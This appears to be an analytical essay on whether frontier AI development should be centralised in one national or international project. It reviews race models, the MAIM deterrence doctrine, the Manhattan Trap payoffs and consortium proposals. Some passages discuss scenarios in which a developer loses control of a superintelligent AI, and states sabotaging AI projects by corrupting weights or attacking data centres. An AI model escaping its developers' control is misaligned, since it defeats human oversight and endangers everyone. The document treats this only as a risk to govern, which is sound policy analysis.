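Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes every form of government control over AI companies, from small equity stakes to full ownership. He sees markets as a way to find out what works. Some of today's leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago, and he doubts that officials choosing winners would have found them. Once officials choose, he argues, companies have more to gain from pleasing them than from improving their products.

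His best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled the routes and fares of American airlines and licensed no new major airline from 1938 to 1978. The economist Alfred Kahn had written that a regulatory commission gradually comes to identify the public interest with the companies it already supervises. President Carter put him in charge of the board, and Kahn decided that the only effective solution was to abolish it. The airlines were private, so the example provides little evidence about state ownership, but it is good evidence about what happens when officials control who may enter a market, and a monopoly would close the market completely.

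Thierer also argues that the United States leads in technology because private investors and entrepreneurs are free to experiment, and that it would lose this advantage by adopting its rivals' centralised methods. His last objection, about speech, is that officials with a say in how a company designs its models could influence the models' answers. He points to the Federal Communications Commission, whose chairman has threatened broadcasters' licences over coverage he disliked. Thierer prefers to deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulation.

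He treats a 5% shareholding and a complete takeover as versions of the same mistake, although his argument about innovation is much weaker against the shareholding. He also says little about catastrophic risk. Trial and error works well when a failed experiment ruins only its investors, but poorly when it could start a pandemic, which is the kind of danger that would lead a government to consider a monopoly.

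Another answer to Thierer is that frontier AI is already too concentrated for a monopoly to destroy much competition. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten companies, and notes that many steps in the chip supply chain can be done by only one to three firms. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) suggests that the industry may end up with a single developer anyway, because the largest developer can spread its enormous costs over the most customers.

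This reply shows that the market, at least for frontier training, is far from Thierer's picture of thousands of entrepreneurs, but it doesn't show that the remaining competition is worthless. Three or four companies can still compete hard on price and quality, and a monopoly would remove that competition.

High costs also need not leave only one company. Suppose training AGI costs $100 billion and customers will pay $250 billion for the results. Two companies that split the revenue would receive $125 billion each, so both could cover their costs. Forethought uses this reasoning to argue that rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. The example slightly overstates the room for competition, because two companies would probably undercut each other and earn less than $250 billion in total. American antitrust law would also be an obstacle to a private monopoly.

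### Why fewer developers might be safer

The best-known formal argument for having fewer developers is a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes a race in which teams can finish sooner by neglecting safety, and it uses five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
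- *µ* measures how much skill matters. When it is large, differences in skill usually decide the race. When it is small, a team gains more by skimping on safety.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind if another wins) to 1 (another team's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

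In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is the extra chance of disaster, *ε*, multiplied by the team's 1/*n* chance of winning. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

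*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least as large as *en*. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams face a 50% risk and five teams an 80% risk. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk falls to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to other cases, with enmity at its maximum of 1.

| How much skill matters | What teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
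|---|---|---|---|
| Little (*µ* = 1) | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Little (*µ* = 1) | Only their own | 67% | 83% |
| Little (*µ* = 1) | Everyone's | 67% | 83% |
| More (*µ* = 4) | Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| More (*µ* = 4) | Only their own | 8% | 33% |
| More (*µ* = 4) | Everyone's | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams increases the risk in every row, but it can lower the risk when skill matters even more and each team knows only its own capability. At *µ* = 8, the risk is about 2.1% with two teams and 1.6% with five, because only weak teams take risks in this version and a weak team is less likely to come first among five.

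In the model, development is safer when teams don't know how close their rivals are, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. This complicates the case for more openness between developers. But secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust one another, and the model does not include negotiation between them.

In the model, a single team would take every precaution, since it would win whatever it did. This is the strongest support for a monopoly in the model, but it requires a monopoly over the whole world. An American monopoly would still face at least one foreign competitor.

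The model assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, that all of them choose their safety levels once, and that the winner takes everything. It leaves out regulators, customers who avoid unsafe products and thieves who copy the leader's work. It also assumes that complete safety is always possible, although a real developer might take every known precaution and still fail because nobody knows enough. A winner that keeps control of its AI counts as a success even if it uses the AI to rule everyone else. Because of these simplifications, the percentages are useful for seeing which changes raise or lower risk, but they are not forecasts.

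### One Western project or several

Forethought examines how merging Western AGI development into one project would affect racing, the concentration of power and the security of model weights. It presents the work as a rough research note.

Merging Western AI companies into one project would reduce racing between them, but perhaps by less than people expect, because teams inside the project could still compete for resources and prestige. The government could also slow a race without a merger, for instance by requiring companies to get approval before training a much more capable model. And competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to win customers who want reliable products. Forethought does not know how these benefits compare with the pressure to cut corners.

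Fewer projects may also be safer regardless of how fast they move, because every project that builds a sufficiently powerful system is another chance to build one that nobody can control. Regulation would have to make each project much safer to offset the added risk of having several.

Power would become more concentrated, because the project would hold more resources than any company does now and would work more closely with the government. Fewer outside experts could expose misconduct, and secret loyalties or a coup would be easier to arrange. Forethought suggests letting several companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But the government could cancel this arrangement at any time, whereas a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive.

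A single project would have better access to government protection, but it would be such an obvious target that foreign spies would probably try harder and start sooner. It could also have more employees and buildings to protect if it grew larger than all the separate companies combined. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep model weights from criminals and minor states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive.

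Forethought concludes that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. It tentatively guesses that centralising would be bad, because the concentration of power would probably outweigh the benefits. That guess depends partly on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%. Someone who put that chance at 50% could accept most of the reasoning and still prefer a single project, if they believed it would be careful.

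They also think that how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are. A well-designed central project might only train the basic models and test their safety, while private companies adapted them and sold access. If several projects continued, the government could make the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. The leader would keep an advantage, but its rivals could never fall hopelessly behind. Both arrangements preserve some of the competition Thierer wants while giving the state control over the most dangerous step.

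### Whether ending the American race would speed up China

A single American project could reduce racing with China by increasing the American lead. If the companies pooled their chips, they might advance faster and have time to slow down when the technology became most dangerous. But bureaucracy might slow the project, it might lose the benefit of competing ideas, or China might interfere, for example by blockading Taiwan's chip factories. The project's leaders might also find it politically difficult to pause after justifying the merger as necessary to beat China.

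China could also respond by merging its own laboratories. Forethought expects that China would speed up and try harder to steal model weights, though it admits that a chip shortage might prevent China from keeping pace. Beijing already steers its companies closely, so it might centralise faster than Washington.

The race model illustrates how much the response matters. In its simplest version, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. With *µ* = 1, if four American companies and one Chinese developer compete with an average enmity of 0.3, the risk is 33%. If the American companies merge and enmity between the two remaining teams reaches 1, the risk rises to 50%. If enmity stays at 0.3, the merger eliminates the risk. The numbers are invented, but a merger that replaces commercial rivals with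 hostile states can make a race more dangerous.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme intended to win a race with China could start that race. They warn that the United States might lose, that the race might cause a war, and that the winner might lose control of its AI.

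A race between states could lead to war partly because AI is hard to measure. Intelligence agencies can count missiles and aircraft, but experts disagree about what even public models can do. Two governments may each believe they are ahead, or each fear that the other is about to make an unbeatable advance. Rendall and colleagues also worry about hurried decisions in a crisis, and about states handing nuclear decisions to AI because they fear being too slow. A secret state project would probably make misjudgements more likely, since customers can at least test the models that companies sell.

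The history of the atomic bomb is a poor test of whether a government monopoly provokes a rival. Soviet scientists started work on their own bomb during the war, before Congress created a government monopoly, and would have continued under any American law.

A domestic monopoly could plausibly intensify the international race, but this is unproven, and the effect would depend heavily on the monopoly's purpose. China would have a strong reason to speed up its own AI development if the project announced that it was seeking permanent military superiority, but much less reason if the project kept dangerous models from terrorists and allowed foreign inspectors to visit.

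### Sabotage and mutual deterrence

A rival state that feared it could not catch up might try to sabotage the American project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes this risk its main argument against what it calls the *monopoly strategy*, in which one project tries to gain exclusive control of advanced AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an American Manhattan Project that uses the Defense Production Act to send AI chips to a compound in the desert. The compound would be easy to see by satellite and vulnerable to missiles, and many of the best researchers would be Chinese nationals. If the project succeeded, China would be at America's mercy, and if the project lost control of its AI, China would suffer too. The paper argues that China would have no reason to wait for either outcome.

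Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. They call this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rivals would begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt training data or weights, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, they could openly attack the software that runs a data centre's cooling or power supply, bomb the building, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think cyberattacks would normally be enough.

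Defending against all of this would be hard. Building a large data centre underground might take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the project's total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and a rival could attack it during construction.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe the threat of attack already exists and could keep the peace if states managed it carefully. They recommend that governments make clear which projects would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors confirm that a site is running only ordinary services. To protect a site's secrets, AI systems might carry out some of the inspections and report only whether the site complied.

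The comparison with nuclear deterrence has weaknesses. Unlike an unmistakable missile launch, a training run can become threatening gradually, and two governments may disagree about when it did. Sabotage also only delays a project unless it destroys every copy of the weights. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would work reliably. They think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They do not rule out such an attack, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An attack would become more likely if one side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

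Data centres have already become targets in war. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, cite Iran's drone attacks on them as an example of how one state can reduce another's AI capacity. Their diagram of the competition also includes attacks on a rival's electricity, water, data and skilled workers. Iran's attacks show that data centres are vulnerable. But they provide little evidence of what China would dare to do to the United States, because Iran has no nuclear weapons and was not trying to stop a superintelligence project.

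The argument about sabotage also applies to private companies. If OpenAI were about to build a system that could overpower the Chinese army, Beijing would have little reason to care whether the company was private or state-owned. A state monopoly differs mainly because it puts more of the work in one place and makes its military purpose harder to deny. Several companies with separate data centres would be harder to stop with one attack, but a single project would be easier to inspect, which would help if both governments wanted to reassure each other.

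### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a national race by accepting, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by its supporters in the United States. These supporters assume that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

A rational China that understood the danger would consider attacking the American project before it was finished. The United States could avoid this in only three ways. China might not realise what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its enormous data centres and power use would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Successful Chinese spying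 would erase the American lead, but preventing it would give China more reason to attack.

The same assumptions also make it more likely that the winner would lose control of the technology. It would have to improve extremely quickly to overtake every other army and AI system before anyone could react, which would leave safety researchers little time to adapt. Even if the researchers kept it under control, the few people in charge could dominate their own country as easily as foreign ones.

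Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. The table gives their example, with the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

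Let *p* be the probability the American government assigns to China holding back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs, a treaty could work even if inspectors often missed cheating.

The result depends heavily on how much a government thinks it would gain by winning alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to be more than 50% sure that China would cooperate. If it were above 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough. Politicians who believe that their scientists can control superintelligence will estimate a much higher payoff than Katzke and Futerman do. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore persuasive to people who already consider a race very dangerous,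 who are also the least likely to start one.

History also gives less support to cooperation than their model does. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers agreeing to limit the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The ban on biological weapons is not a good counterexample, because the states that mattered had nuclear weapons as a substitute and the Soviet Union cheated anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary halt to fail because armies want the abilities it would forbid. Katzke and Futerman reply that verification is practical as long as superintelligence requires huge, visible data centres, but they acknowledge that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this.

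Both papers are about a state that tries to gain a decisive lead over the rest of the world, so neither is an argument against every domestic monopoly. A government that banned private frontier development and then moved slowly, with foreign inspectors present, would avoid much of the danger they describe, but it would have to convince its rivals that it was moving slowly.

### Monopolies shared between states

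Several proposals would give the monopoly to a group of countries to end the international race. They differ in what they reserve for the group and in whether China could belong to it.

| | MAGIC | International monopoly | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | All states that sign | Ideally most states, including rivals | The United States and its allies |
| Reserved for the group | All advanced AI development | Key inputs, such as the most advanced chips | Frontier training runs |
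| Universities could | Work on narrow AI | Write code and analyse data, but not own enough computing for the most powerful models | Train models below a compute limit |
| Firms could | Build and sell narrow AI | Develop software and smaller models | Join the partnership, or train below the limit |

MAGIC, the consortium that would be the world's only lawful developer of advanced AI, would restrict outsiders the most. Its members would share the benefits of its work among themselves. A hospital could still develop a program that reads scans, but a university could not build a more capable general-purpose model even if it had the money. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately do not address whether governments would agree to this, which is a large omission because one powerful country outside the consortium could restart the race.

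Emery-Xu and colleagues base their international monopoly on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American plan of 1946. The report argued that inspectors could never reliably separate peaceful nuclear work from military work while individual countries controlled it. It proposed that an international body control uranium from the mine onwards, so that inspectors would only have to check whether anyone else was handling it. An equivalent body for AI would control the supply of advanced chips or other essential inputs. It would not need to examine every training run, because nobody else would have enough computing power for a dangerous one.

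Researchers outside the body could still write software and prepare data, and could presumably apply to use its machines. This would suit universities fairly well, since they already depend on shared computers for large experiments. Companies would lose more, because they would have to give up the data centres that now set them apart from their competitors.

The 1946 plan failed because the Soviet Union would not accept it while the United States kept its bombs. A modern version would face similar distrust. A group of countries could take over the international body and shut out the rest, which poorer states would have particular reason to fear. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest putting the body's data centres where any major power could destroy them, or designing chips so that several countries have to approve a large training run. They also warn that a monopoly on the most advanced AI would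 not be enough if much weaker models could help someone make a biological weapon. They think it is too early to say whether a monopoly would work better than limits on the spread of AI or inspections.

Forethought has considered a more commercial arrangement, modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium that began building a shared satellite network in 1964. Members of Intelsat voted in proportion to the shares they owned, so the United States could lead without owning everything. In a similar AGI project, members would pay for and use the technology as shared infrastructure. This might attract American support more easily than MAGIC, but a country with a small share would have little protection if the largest shareholder wanted to use AI for its own purposes.

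Belfield proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would carry out frontier training runs at a few secure sites, as part of a wider system of safety rules, international inspections and controls on advanced chips. Countries that did not enforce the safety rules could not import the chips. The compute limit would rise over time, so most academics and small companies would face no extra regulation. Belfield argues that this partnership could be more legitimate, secure and peaceful than a project run by a single country or a large technology company.

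The partnership would be easier to start than the other two because its members already trust each other and control most of the chip supply chain. They would begin with a pilot project, invest more if it succeeded, and then bring in the remaining frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries come last in Belfield's plan, so China would watch an American-led project absorb competing projects for several years before being offered a deal. During those years, China would have the same reasons to race against the project or sabotage it as it would if the monopoly were purely American.
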